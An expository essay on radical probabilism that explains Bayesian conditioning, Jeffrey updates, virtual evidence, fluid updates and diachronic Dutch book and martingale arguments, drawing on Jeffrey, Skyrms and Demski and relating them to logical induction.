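# Logical induction as a formal model of radical probabilism, compared with Solomonoff induction

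## What does ordinary Bayesian updating assume about evidence and belief?

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats beliefs as probabilities and studies how evidence ought to change them. On its standard view, a rational change of belief always starts from some proposition that the person has learned for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this view and, from the 1950s on, developed radical probabilism, which holds that a person can rationally change her beliefs without learning any proposition for certain.

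Much later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Abram Demski argued that logical induction is one specific way to fill in the details of Jeffrey's view. He also argued that it has similar benefits to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting sequences of data, while assuming less about how the data arrive. Both claims are about which assumptions of the standard view can be dropped, so the standard view needs explaining first.

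### Credence and coherence

Bayesians represent the strength of a belief as a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a gambler is considering a racehorse called Mudrunner, which runs well on wet ground. The horse comes from an example by Jeffrey, but the numbers are invented.

| | Mudrunner wins | Mudrunner loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy course | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
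| Dry course | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

These credences are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Exactly one of the four possibilities is true, and their credences are non-negative and sum to 1. The credence in any broader proposition, such as "Mudrunner wins", is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

The best-known argument that credences should behave like this is based on bets. Suppose that a credence of 0.75 in a proposition makes it acceptable to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and likewise for other credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* considers an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition A and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for a ticket on A and $30 for a ticket on not-A, or $105 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she collects $100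 and loses $5 whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. The word "coherent" comes from the same argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti used it in 1937 for credences that are safe from a Dutch book.

The argument has weak points. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse to bet on something she is sure of, so her bets do not reflect her credences. Losing money also looks like a practical reason to change one's credences, when one might want a reason to do with truth. Some Bayesians therefore argue from accuracy instead. If error is measured by squared distance from the truth, the agent above would have done better with credences of 0.725 and 0.275, whether A was true or false. Both arguments concern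 credences held at a single time. Whether a betting argument can also justify rules for changing credences is more disputed.

### Conditioning

The gambler also has credences on a supposition. The conditional probability of H given E is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Her credence in a win is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 given mud and 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 given dry ground. She has both numbers before she learns whether the ground is muddy or dry.

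Under conditioning, a person who learns E adopts her old conditional probabilities given E as her new credences. Suppose she learns that the course is muddy. She drops the two dry possibilities to 0 and multiplies the two muddy ones by 1 / 0.40, or 2.5, so that they sum to 1 again. A muddy win now has probability 0.75 and a muddy loss 0.25, so her credence in a win rises from 0.42 to 0.75. The update rules out the dry possibilities but keeps the ratio between the muddy ones, so a win on a muddy course is still three times as probable as a loss.

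The rule is appealing partly because it reproduces much of scientists' good sense about evidence. For instance, a successful prediction confirms a theory more when the predicted effect was more surprising. General relativity implies that the Sun bends starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending during the 1919 eclipse. When a theory H implies an effect E, "H and E" has the same probability as H alone, so conditioning on E divides the credence in H by the prior credence in E. A theory with credence 0.1 rises to 0.5 if the effect had credence 0.2, but only to 0.125 if the effect had credence 0.8.

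### The five assumptions

The definition of conditional probability relates credences held at one time, whereas conditioning connects two times. Something further has to license the step. Demski divides classical Bayesianism, the view that every rational change of credence is conditioning on an observed proposition, into five assumptions. (Jeffrey's less flattering name for the view was "dogmatic probabilism".)

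1. A rational agent has different credences at different times.
2. At each time, those credences are coherent.
3. Only observations, meaning propositions that the agent learns, give reasons for changing credences. Demski calls this empiricism.
4. Once the agent has observed a proposition, her credence in it is 1. Demski calls this the dogmatism of perception.
5. When the agent observes E, probabilities conditional on E stay as they were. This is rigidity. In its general form, the requirement covers any change in the credence in E, and it holds fixed the probabilities conditional on not-E as well.

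Certainty and rigidity together yield conditioning. Write P for the old credences and Q for the new ones, and let H be any proposition:

Q(H) = Q(H and E) = Q(H | E), because Q(E) = 1;

Q(H | E) = P(H | E), by rigidity, and so Q(H) = P(H | E).

Jeffrey states in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that, as long as the old and new credences in E are both above 0, a change in belief amounts to conditioning on E if and only if the person becomes certain of E and the probability of every other proposition given E stays the same. A person who doubts that either condition holds in a given case should therefore not condition on E.

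Empiricism is the further assumption that credences should change only in response to observations. The algebra only establishes how to respond to an observation, so, read literally, it would let a person's credences change when no evidence comes. Bayesians usually prevent this by treating "no evidence" as learning a trivial truth, which rules out no possibility and multiplies every credence by 1, so every credence must stay the same.

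Some cases strain these assumptions. In Jeffrey's version of the racing story, the gambler looks up at a very cloudy sky. Her credence in mud rises, and her credence in a win rises with it, but she becomes certain of neither. One can reply that she was certain of something else, perhaps of how the sky looked to her, but Jeffrey and his opponents disagree about whether any such proposition exists. Certainty is also permanent under conditioning. If P(E) = 1, then P(E | F) = 1 for every F with positive probability, so no later observation can lower the credence in E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives William Talbott's example of a man who is certain one evening in March 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner. A year later he has forgotten, and his credence has fallen below 1, a change that conditioning cannot produce.

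Rigidity can fail too. Suppose our gambler learns for certain that the course is muddy, then goes back over race records she has known by heart for years. She notices that Mudrunner's wins on mud all came against poor horses, and settles on a 0.6 probability of a win, where conditioning would have given 0.75. She reached 0.6 by thinking about evidence she already had, without observing anything new. A defender of rigidity may reply that she learned more than "the course is muddy" and should condition on everything she learned, but that reply works only when the extra item is a further observation.

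Jeffrey keeps the first two of the five assumptions, that credences change and that they are coherent at each time. He gives up empiricism, certainty and rigidity as general requirements. His view generalises the classical one, since conditioning remains correct wherever its two conditions hold. He is best known for what is now called the Jeffrey update, a rule that keeps rigidity without certainty, but he did not think every rational change had to follow that rule either. Demski treats the disagreement over certainty as less important, because many people who update by conditioning already say that nothing empirical deserves a credence of 1, and a radical probabilist is free to use 0 and 1. He sees the rejection of rigidity and empiricism as the serious departure. He also insists that radical probabilism is still Bayesian in the sense he cares about, because it takes probabilities to be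 somebody's degrees of belief.

### Logical omniscience

Jeffrey still requires coherence, which is a much stronger demand than it looks. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so its credence is the sum of the credences in all the possibilities, which is 1. A coherent reasoner who has credences about logical truths is therefore already certain of every one of them, including those that nobody has proved. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

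Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss we did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and we have not done the calculation. We can settle the question about the digit by thinking, without observing anything further, but thinking cannot tell us how the coin fell.

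Now let D be the claim that this digit is a 7, and suppose that D is true. Then D follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies D. By the laws of probability, if A implies B then P(A) is no greater than P(B). A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of D as of 1 + 1 = 2, so her credence in D must be 1. If D is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and her credence in D must be 0. A sensible credence for someone who has not done the calculation is about 0.1, but coherence rules this out. A perfect Bayesian also learns nothing by doing the calculation, because she already gave the result credence 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing.

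This idealisation produces wrong answers about real episodes in science. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implies the anomalous motion of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in his theory, although he had collected no new data. His credence in the old data was already 1, so conditioning on them could not have raised his confidence.

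In 1983, several philosophers, including Jeffrey, replied that Einstein did learn the logical fact that his theory implies the data, and could have conditioned on that. This requires him to have been less than certain of a logical fact beforehand. Bas van Fraassen objected that such uncertainty contradicts the coherence that the rest of the account depends on. John Earman added the case of a physics student who hears that relativity implies the Mercury data before she hears anything else about relativity. She immediately assigns that logical fact a credence of 1, and her confidence in Newton's theory falls. Because her credence in the fact never rose from a lower value, conditioning on it cannot explain the fall.

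Other defenders treat coherence as an ideal that describes how credences would fit together if all went well, and which nobody is obliged to reach immediately. That seems a fair defence of coherence, but it does not help someone who wants to know what credence to have in D now. Another option is to apply the law about implications only after the reasoner has proved the implication in question. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which was the original problem.

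### Two lines of work

Uncertain evidence and the effects of thinking raise separate objections to Bayesian updating, and for a long time different people pursued them. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem with logical truths by 1950. Jeffrey's dissertation, to which Demski tentatively traces radical probabilism, also dates from the 1950s. But Jeffrey seems to have reached his view by declining to accept assumptions he thought unjustified, without any concern about logic or limited computing power. He published his racehorse example in 1965.

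A year earlier, in 1964, Ray Solomonoff had published a wholly classical theory of prediction, which assumes logical omniscience and learns by conditioning. It predicts as well as any computable method, up to a limited amount of error, but no computer can carry it out exactly. "Logical Induction" (2016) starts from the objection to logical omniscience. It weakens the requirement that there be no Dutch book, requiring only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the credences without limit, and gives an algorithm that meets this weaker requirement.

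Demski connected the two lines of thought in 2020. He thinks radical probabilism is worth having because of the effects of thinking, and writes that he cannot imagine much interest in it otherwise. He is more guarded about the comparison with Solomonoff induction, and calls its connection to radical probabilism "notably weaker" than that of the rest of his essay.

Dropping certainty and rigidity calls for caution. Under these assumptions, the starting credences and the observations together determine every later credence, and one can prove theorems about where a reasoner's credences end up. Without them, as Demski says, almost any change of credence can be rational, except raising one from 0. Can one drop these assumptions and still have strong guarantees of learning?

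## What changes of belief does radical probabilism allow?

Suppose someone looks at a cloth in dim light and comes away with credence 0.8 that it is red. Her new credence seems reasonable, but it is hard to name anything she has learned for certain that explains it. She may be certain that she had some experience or other, but conditioning on that would not take her to 0.8. The case comes from *Radical Probabilism*, where Demski presents it in an invented conversation between Jeffrey and a classical Bayesian.

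Jeffrey discusses a case, borrowed from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, in which a woman listens to a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally probable. When she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Jeffrey grants that definite features of the sound justified the change. But she cannot describe those features in a sentence that she now fully believes, and she would not recognise the right sentence if someone else wrote it. She could condition on everything she has newly become certain of, but Jeffrey thinks this would leave out too much of what changed her mind.

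In *Decision*, a chapter of an online book, Jeffrey (1999) recalls meeting David Dinkins, the mayor of New York, on Broadway. He and his wife noticed police and cameramen around a distinguished man with a moustache, and smiled tentatively. The man came over and shook hands, and by the end they had no doubt who he was. They could have put some of their evidence into words, for instance by saying that the people in uniform were police. But even those claims were uncertain, since everyone there might have been an actor.

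### Jeffrey updates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides conditioning into two stages. First, a person's credence in some evidence E rises to 1. Then she infers her other new credences from that change. Jeffrey's rule keeps the second stage but allows the new credence in E to be less than 1.

Write P for the old credences and Q for the new ones, and let H be any proposition. If the new credences are coherent, then

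Q(H) = Q(H | E) Q(E) + Q(H | not-E) Q(not-E).

Rigidity requires that Q(H | E) = P(H | E) and that Q(H | not-E) = P(H | not-E). Substituting the old conditional probabilities for the new ones gives the Jeffrey update:

Q(H) = P(H | E) Q(E) + P(H | not-E) Q(not-E).

The new credence in H is a weighted average of the credences that conditioning on E and conditioning on not-E would produce. If Q(E) is 1, the second term disappears and the rule reduces to conditioning on E. The gambler's credence in a win was 0.75 given mud and 0.20 given dry ground. If the cloudy sky raises her credence in mud from 0.4 to 0.7, her credence in a win rises from 0.42 to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.585.

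The rule also works with more than two alternatives, provided that exactly one of them is true and rigidity holds for each. In *Probability*, an earlier chapter of the same book, a pathologist examines tissue from a pancreatic tumour and afterwards has credences of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in three diagnoses. The patient's chances of surviving five years under these diagnoses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, so her credence in survival should be 0.4/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.9/2, or about 0.683. The calculation doesn't use her credences in the diagnoses from before the examination.

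Rigidity is plausible in the Shakespeare case. Jeffrey considers the hypothesis that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this probable if the reader is Olivier and improbable if he is Gielgud, and the voice gives her no reason to change either judgement. Her credence in the hypothesis falls only because she now thinks she is listening to Gielgud.

Rigidity can fail even when the evidence is certain. *Probability* gives the example of a bag of jelly beans in which half of the green ones are lime and half are mint. You pull out a bean and see that it is green, but you also know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of this particular shade. Your credence in mint should now be 2/3, whereas rigidity relative to "the bean is green" would keep it at 1/2. If you had instead learned the colour from a reliable telegram that just said "Green", rigidity would have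 held. You can repair this case by conditioning on the exact shade, if you can describe it.

Some researchers have defended the Jeffrey update as the smallest change in a person's credences that gives E its new value, and theorems support this for several ways of measuring the size of a change. Jeffrey welcomes these theorems because he thinks they show that the measures are good ones, but he denies that they justify his rule. The rule is correct when rigidity holds and has no justification otherwise.

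The rule takes the 0.8 for the red cloth as given and does not explain it. A Bayesian may object to this, but conditioning also takes it as given that some proposition has gone to 1. As Demski says, Bayesian updates do not explain where updates come from either.

### Why the order matters

When a person conditions on two propositions, the order makes no difference, because she ends up with her old probabilities conditional on both. The order of Jeffrey updates can matter. Demski gives an example with two somewhat correlated propositions, A and B. The first three rows below follow his calculation, and the last two reverse the order of the updates. All figures are percentages.

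| | A and B | B, not A | A, not B | Neither | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Move B to 60 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 52 | 60 |
| Then move A to 60 | 41.54 | 20 | 18.46 | 20 | 60 | 61.54 |
| Start again: move A to 60 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 60 | 52 |
| Then move B to 60 | 41.54 | 18.46 | 20 | 20 | 61.54 | 60 |

To move B from 50 to 60 per cent, we multiply the two possibilities in which B is true by 60/50 and the other two by 40/50. Because A and B are correlated, this also raises A to 52 per cent. To move A from 52 to 60 per cent, we multiply the possibilities in which A is true by 60/52 and the others by 40/48, but this makes B overshoot to 61.54 per cent. If we adjust A first, A overshoots instead.

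According to Demski, Jeffrey regarded this as a bug, although he seemed to accept order dependence in some circumstances. Order dependence doesn't make either final set of credences incoherent. "Move A to 60 per cent" specifies only where a credence should end up, so the evidence needed depends on where it starts. Taking A from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, but taking it from 52 to 60 multiplies them by only about 1.38. The two orders therefore represent different pairs of evidence, and we should not expect them to give the same result.

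### Virtual evidence

One way to describe evidence is by its strength. When a person conditions on a proposition D, she multiplies her odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of D if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. With virtual evidence, she does the same multiplication without specifying D. She supplies a ratio such as 3:2, multiplies her credence in the hypothesis by 3 and her credence in its negation by 2, and rescales both so that they sum to 1.

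In Demski's example, a ratio of 3:2 in favour of B takes B from 50 to 60 per cent, exactly as the Jeffrey update did. The difference appears when we apply the same ratio to A:

| | A and B | B, not A | A, not B | Neither | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 3:2 for B | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 52 | 60 |
| Then 3:2 for A | 42.86 | 19.05 | 19.05 | 19.05 | 61.90 | 61.90 |
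| Start again: 3:2 for A | 36 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 60 | 52 |
| Then 3:2 for B | 42.86 | 19.05 | 19.05 | 19.05 | 61.90 | 61.90 |

In either order, the updates multiply the probability that A and B are both true by 3 × 3, the probability of each case where only one is true by 3 × 2, and the probability that both are false by 2 × 2. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, and rescaling at the end does not change this.

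The two methods also differ when an update is repeated. If we move B to 60 per cent and then move it to 60 per cent again, the second step changes nothing. If we start from even odds and apply a ratio of 3:2 for B twice, the odds become 9:4, or about 69 per cent. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* attributes this difference to the kind of input each rule takes. Jeffrey's rule takes a probability distribution, whereas the rule for virtual evidence takes a "fuzzy predicate", which in effect scores how well each possibility fits the evidence. The paper also warns that researchers use the terminology in this area inconsistently.

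The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the best-known advocate of virtual evidence, argued for it over Jeffrey's rule in his book "Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems". As Demski reports the argument, virtual evidence requires us to judge whether the new evidence is independent of what we already have, which is easier in practice than judging whether rigidity holds. Pearl also gave an example in which rigidity fails and a careless Jeffrey update produces nonsense, while virtual evidence gives the right answer.

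Demski thinks the two men largely agreed, though readers could easily take this as an attack on Jeffrey. Jeffrey's essay "Epistemology Probabilized" is mainly about updating on likelihood ratios. His motive was practical, since we often want to use an expert's advice without knowing which observations led to it.

Demski illustrates this with an ancient artefact that might be the work of aliens. A metallurgist says that her test results had a probability of 80 per cent if the metal came from Earth and 20 per cent if it did not, a ratio of 4:1 for an earthly origin. An anthropologist who studies the style favours aliens by 2:1. If their evidence is independent, we multiply 4:1 by 1:2 and get 2:1 for an earthly origin. An observer who started with odds of 3:1 for Earth should therefore move to 6:1, or about 86 per cent. If the observer instead treated the experts' figures as new credences for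 two Jeffrey updates, the observer would move to 80 per cent after hearing the metallurgist and then to 33 per cent after hearing the anthropologist. The final figure would not depend on the metallurgist's evidence or the observer's starting odds.

Demski admits that the word "independence" is "a bit murky" here, because it usually means that one event does not change the probability of another, and virtual evidence is not an event in the probability space. We must also check that the expert has supplied a likelihood ratio. If the anthropologist's 2:1 already includes her general knowledge of how rarely aliens leave artefacts, multiplying it by our own odds counts that knowledge twice.

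*Decision* gives a related version of Jeffrey's own rule, which describes a change by the factors Q(E)/P(E) and Q(not-E)/P(not-E), the ratios of new to old credence in E and not-E. When B moves from 50 to 60 per cent, these are 1.2 and 0.8. The factors are not likelihoods, and we cannot simply reuse them elsewhere. If the credence in A is 52 per cent, multiplying it by 1.2 and the credence in not-A by 0.8 gives credences that sum to 1.008. But the ratio between the factors is 3:2, the same virtual evidence we used above, and we can reuse this ratio if we rescale the resulting credences to sum to 1.

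Demski says a classical Bayesian can't adopt virtual evidence as a convenient shorthand if she keeps the standard definition of conditional probability. That definition needs values for both P(H and E) and P(E) before the update, and virtual evidence has neither. She might add a suitable proposition to her probability space afterwards, but she would be choosing it to fit an update she had already made.

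### Fluid updates

Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence do not require certainty. Radical probabilism also allows non-rigid changes of credence, which Demski calls fluid updates.

He contrasts two attitudes to surprising evidence. Someone might say that if a UFO landed in her yard and little green men came out, she would believe she was hallucinating. She has worked out this response in advance. But she might also say that if she saw a convincing proof that P = NP, a famous claim in computer science that most experts expect to be false, she would not know what to think and would have to consider it carefully. Even if she now has a conditional credence given such a proof, she does not regard it as settling what she will believe after studying one. The proof may show that she was mistaken about other problems, and she may end up with credences that none of her earlier conditional probabilities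 matched. The betting argument for rigidity applies only to people who know how they will update, so it does not show that she is irrational.

Demski is most interested in the effects of longer thinking, but fluid updates also cover more ordinary changes. A forecaster may lower a credence because she remembers being overconfident in similar situations. A scientist may begin to distrust a theory after a run of surprises, even though she has no better one. Conditioning fits the scientist's case badly, because under conditioning a theory loses credence only to rivals that predicted the data better. She moves credence to "something I have not thought of", which makes no definite predictions, so conditioning can hardly justify the shift.

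A single fluid update can be almost anything, though sequences of changes face further constraints. Even so, as Demski also points out, every change that leaves credences of 0 at 0 is a Jeffrey update if we divide the possibilities finely enough. Jeffrey had already given a short proof for any finite probability space. Let the alternatives be the finest possibilities, each of which settles whether every proposition is true or false. Given one of these possibilities, H has the same probability before and after the update, either 1 or 0, so rigidity always holds.

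The gambler who went back over the race records shows how little this achieves. Her move to a credence of 0.6 in a win was not rigid relative to "the course is muddy". Relative to the four finest possibilities, it was:

| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy, wins | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Muddy, loses | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Dry, wins | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, loses | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

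We can therefore describe her change as a Jeffrey update on these four alternatives, or as virtual evidence with likelihoods in the ratio 2:4:0:0. But we found those numbers by dividing her new credences by her old ones, so we had to know her conclusion before we could write down the evidence for it. The Jeffrey formula doesn't help either, because it only gives her credence in a win as the sum of her new credences in the possibilities where Mudrunner wins, and any coherent person adds those up already. Jeffrey says that using the finest possibilities is "simply to start over from scratch". A useful set of alternatives has to be coarser, so that a few new credences determine many others. Demski similarly allows that there may be no point in seeing fluid updates this way, though he likes to say that every update is Bayesian "with the right virtual evidence".

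A change is therefore rigid or fluid only relative to some set of alternatives. In the first table, the first step was a Jeffrey update on B and the second was a Jeffrey update on A. Over the two steps, the probability of A given B rose from 60 to 67.5 per cent, so together they were not rigid relative to B.

### Must some observation be certain?

The classical Bayesian can still insist that every uncertain judgement rests on something the person observed for certain. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski has her defend this claim for the red cloth. She first claims to be certain that she experienced looking at the cloth, and Jeffrey answers that she is not even certain it was cloth. She falls back on the experience of looking at whatever it was, but that does not explain a credence of 0.8 in red. She then tries the light reaching her retinas and the activity of individual light-sensitive cells,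 but she has no detailed knowledge of either. The retina also processes the cells' signals before sending anything to the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes the result again. Jeffrey concludes that nothing is certain at any stage. He accuses her of "inner-outer hocus pocus" (the real Jeffrey's phrase) because she assumes a clear boundary between signals still outside her and signals she has observed.

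A Bayesian can still update by conditioning when the only problem is noise. If a telephone line crackles, the listener may doubt what the caller said but have no doubt about what she heard. She can then condition on "I received this signal" and allow for the noise in her conditional probabilities. Suppose the signal had a probability of 0.04 if the cloth is red and 0.01 if it is not, and her prior credence in red was 0.5. Conditioning on the signal raises that credence to 0.8. A radical probabilist who applies virtual evidence of 4:1 in favor of red gets the same number.

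The dispute is about what is needed to justify the number. The Bayesian needs the signal to be a proposition that had a probability before it arrived, both overall and under each hypothesis about the cloth. This is reasonable for an instrument with a fixed list of possible readings, but much less so for the listener who recognises Gielgud, because she cannot state the proposition, let alone say how probable it was. The Bayesian could reply that the listener conditioned on hidden evidence she cannot report, but that would not tell her how to update. The reply is weaker still for the gambler who rethinks old records, since no new signal reached her from outside.

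If Bayesians may not draw a line between the person and the world, Jeffrey needs to explain how to do without one. Demski concedes that Jeffrey "doesn't exactly give us a way to handle that problem" and offers only an abstraction that fits the problem better. Something in any actual reasoner has to turn light or sound into a change of credence, and whatever does this marks a boundary. Jeffrey's rule applies only once the new credence in "the cloth is red" is in place.

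## If Bayes' rule is not required, what still makes a change of belief irrational?

Radical probabilism lets a person move to almost any new credences, as long as they are coherent. Classical Bayesians have an argument that this is too permissive, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. It aims to show that anyone who plans to update other than by conditioning will accept bets that are bound to lose money.

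### A betting argument for conditioning

Suppose a person has credence 0.5 in E and 0.8 in H given E, so her credence in "H and E" is 0.4. Tomorrow she will learn whether E is true. If she learns E, conditioning would give her a credence of 0.8 in H, but she has announced that she will adopt 0.6 instead. An opponent who knows her plan sells her three tickets today, each at the price her credences make fair.

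| Ticket | Price today |
|---|---|
| Pays $1 if H and E are both true | $0.40 |
| Pays $0.80 if E is false | $0.40 |
| Pays $0.20 if E is true | $0.10 |
| Total | $0.90 |

If E is false, only the second ticket pays, so she gets $0.80 back and has lost $0.10. If E is true, the third ticket pays $0.20 and the first has become a simple ticket on H. Her credence in H is now 0.6, so she willingly sells that ticket to the opponent for $0.60. She has again received $0.80 in total and lost $0.10.

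Buying the first two tickets amounts to buying a ticket on H for $0.80 that is refunded if E is false. If E is true, she sells that ticket for $0.60 and loses $0.20. The third ticket spreads this loss so that she loses the same amount whether or not E is true. In the version Skyrms (1993) gives in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, the loss always equals the gap between the planned credence and the conditional probability, multiplied by the credence in E. If she planned a credence above 0.8, the opponent would reverse every trade. If she plans to condition, the opponent gains nothing by waiting for the evidence, and coherent credences already protect her from a sure loss on bets made today.

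Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, objects that the argument fails because a sensible person looks ahead before she bets, and so will see the trap and refuse the tickets. Skyrms replies that refusing today doesn't help if the opponent comes back tomorrow. If E turns out true, she will still sell him a ticket on H for $0.60. By her present credences the ticket would then be worth $0.80, so she has a 0.5 probability of losing $0.20, an expected loss of $0.10. If the opponent adds a tiny bonus to each trade, she will even prefer the certain loss, because it comes with four bonuses and refusing today brings at most one. The opponent has good reason to return, because if he shares her credences and updates by conditioning, he will gladly pay $0.60 for a ticket he values at $0.80.

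I think Skyrms has the better argument in this exchange, but his reply relies on the same announced plan as the original argument. The opponent has to decide today whether to sell her the tickets or buy them from her. Suppose she has no plan, and after learning E her credence in H turns out to be 0.9. If the opponent buys back the ticket on H as he intended, she spends $0.90 and collects $1.10. If he doesn't buy it back, the result depends on whether H is true, so he has no sure profit either way. Skyrms builds the plan into his set-up, where the updating rule is "public knowledge", and he says that the argument "does not show that one must have an updating rule". The argument also assumes that she becomes certain of E or of its negation. Without that assumption, according to Demski, it could support rigidity at most.

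A sure loss counts against a person's credences only if the opponent knows no more than she does, since a better-informed opponent can take money from anybody, for instance by betting on a race after hearing the result. A classical Bayesian can object that something in her brain produces her new credences, so in a sense she has a rule even if she doesn't know it, and an opponent who had worked it out could exploit her. That is true, but such an opponent would know more than she does. The gambler who reread her race records and settled on 0.6 instead of 0.75 had no idea beforehand that she would do so, and neither did anyone else. Logical induction draws the line differently and admits any opponent whose strategy a computer can run efficiently.

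### What an opponent can exploit without knowing the rule

A person who has no updating rule can still be open to a sure loss. *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) starts with an example from ordinary markets. Suppose an apple costs $1 and an orange $3 today, while tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader takes $3 today for a promise to deliver an orange tomorrow, spends $2 on two apples and keeps the remaining $1. Even if apples are worth only $1 tomorrow, selling one will cover the price of the orange. To make this profit, the trader doesn't need to know which prices will come or why they will change, only that today's prices are inconsistent with all of tomorrow's possible prices.

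The same reasoning applies when the goods are tickets on propositions and the prices are a person's credences. Let P be her credences today and Q her credences tomorrow, whatever they turn out to be. Skyrms considers one ticket that pays $1 if Q(A) = r and A is true, and another that pays $1 if Q(A) = r.

If her credence in A tomorrow is not r, both tickets are worthless. If it is r, the first has become a ticket on A, which she will price at r dollars, while the second is worth exactly $1. So tomorrow the first ticket will be worth r times as much as the second whatever happens, and it must cost r times as much today. Otherwise an opponent can buy whichever is too cheap and sell the other. In terms of credences,

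P(A and Q(A) = r) = r × P(Q(A) = r).

Summing both sides over all the values r that her credence might take tomorrow gives P(A) on the left and her present expectation of Q(A) on the right. Her credence today must therefore equal the credence she expects, on average, to have tomorrow. This is the martingale property, and its derivation does not depend on how she gets from P to Q.

*Radical Probabilism* shows the loss more quickly. Suppose the gambler's credence in a win is 0.42, but she thinks an evening with the race records is equally likely to change it to 0.3 or 0.7, for an average of 0.5. An opponent buys a ticket on the win from her for $0.42. He also sells her, for $0.50, a contract that pays her tomorrow's credence in dollars. The next day he sells the ticket back to her at her new price, whatever it is, and uses the money to settle the contract. He keeps $0.08, and to plan the trades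 he only had to know her present opinion about how her credence would change.

The martingale property restricts the whole range of changes that she foresees, not any single change after the fact. A jump from 0.42 to 0.7 is fine as long as she also thought there was enough chance of moving down. This restriction rules out some Jeffrey updates. Her credence in mud was 0.4, and a cloudy sky would raise it to 0.7. If she thinks a cloudy sky and a clear one equally likely, a clear sky must lower it to 0.1. If a clear sky would lower it only to 0.3, she is open to a sure loss, even though both updates could follow Jeffrey's rule exactly.

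This property also constrains a person who learns E without a plan for how to respond. If she will know tomorrow whether E is true, we can apply the property to "H and E", which implies that, given E, her expected new credence in H must be P(H | E). In Lewis's example she may end up at 0.6 or at 0.9, but given E she must expect 0.8 on average. Demski argues more generally in a later essay, *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), that conditional probabilities have to predict a person's updates only in expectation, unless she can anticipate exactly how she will update. The argument for conditioning is the special case in which she foresees only one possible credence after learning E, so the average equals that credence.

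Skyrms also explains when Jeffrey's rule is compulsory. Suppose the gambler will see the ground the day after tomorrow, and everything she learns before then bears only on whether it is muddy. Once she sees it, her credence in a win will be 0.75 if it is muddy and 0.20 if it is not. Tomorrow's credence in a win must be an average of these two values, weighted by her credence in mud. If her credence in mud is 0.7, her credence in a win must therefore be 0.585, as Jeffrey's rule requires. The argument fails if she might learn something else before seeing the ground, for example about the jockey. Conditioning needs a similar assumption, that she learns the truth about E and nothing else.

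These results depend on assumptions. Skyrms supposes that there are finitely many possible sets of prices tomorrow, that the person will trade any finite quantity at her current prices, and that a dollar tomorrow is worth a dollar today. The person also needs credences about her own future credences, which some philosophers have found suspicious. Skyrms thinks these are less problematic than ordinary credences, because tomorrow will settle what her credence is, whereas nothing may ever settle whether A is true.

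To derive the martingale property, Skyrms supposes that everyone eventually learns the truth about everything, "perhaps on Judgment Day". He regards this assumption as much stronger than his earlier ones, though the ordinary Dutch book argument for coherence needs it too. An intuitionist, who may not accept that every question has an answer to be found, could reject it. Skyrms allows that such a person's credences could be coherent without obeying the classical laws of probability.

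### Do credences have to settle down?

If the days go on for ever, the martingale property holds from each day to the next, so the person must be certain that her credence in any given proposition will converge to some limit.

To see why, suppose an opponent buys a ticket on A whenever her credence falls below 0.4 and sells it back whenever her credence rises above 0.6. Each round trip earns him at least $0.20. But if her credences have the martingale property, she expects no strategy of trading at her prices to make a profit on average. The most he can lose is the $0.40 he paid for a ticket he never sells. So she expects at most 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 round trips, and she must give probability 0 to infinitely many. The same holds for any other two levels, however close, and a credence that never crosses any gap infinitely often must converge.

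Skyrms took up this question in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1995), and his later paper summarizes the result as "Coherence entails convergence". The standard theorem assumes countable additivity, which means that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the credence that one of them is true equals the sum of the credences in each. A betting argument for countable additivity has to allow infinitely many bets at once, which de Finetti would not have liked. Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) recovered a version of the convergence result that needs only finitely many bets at each time.

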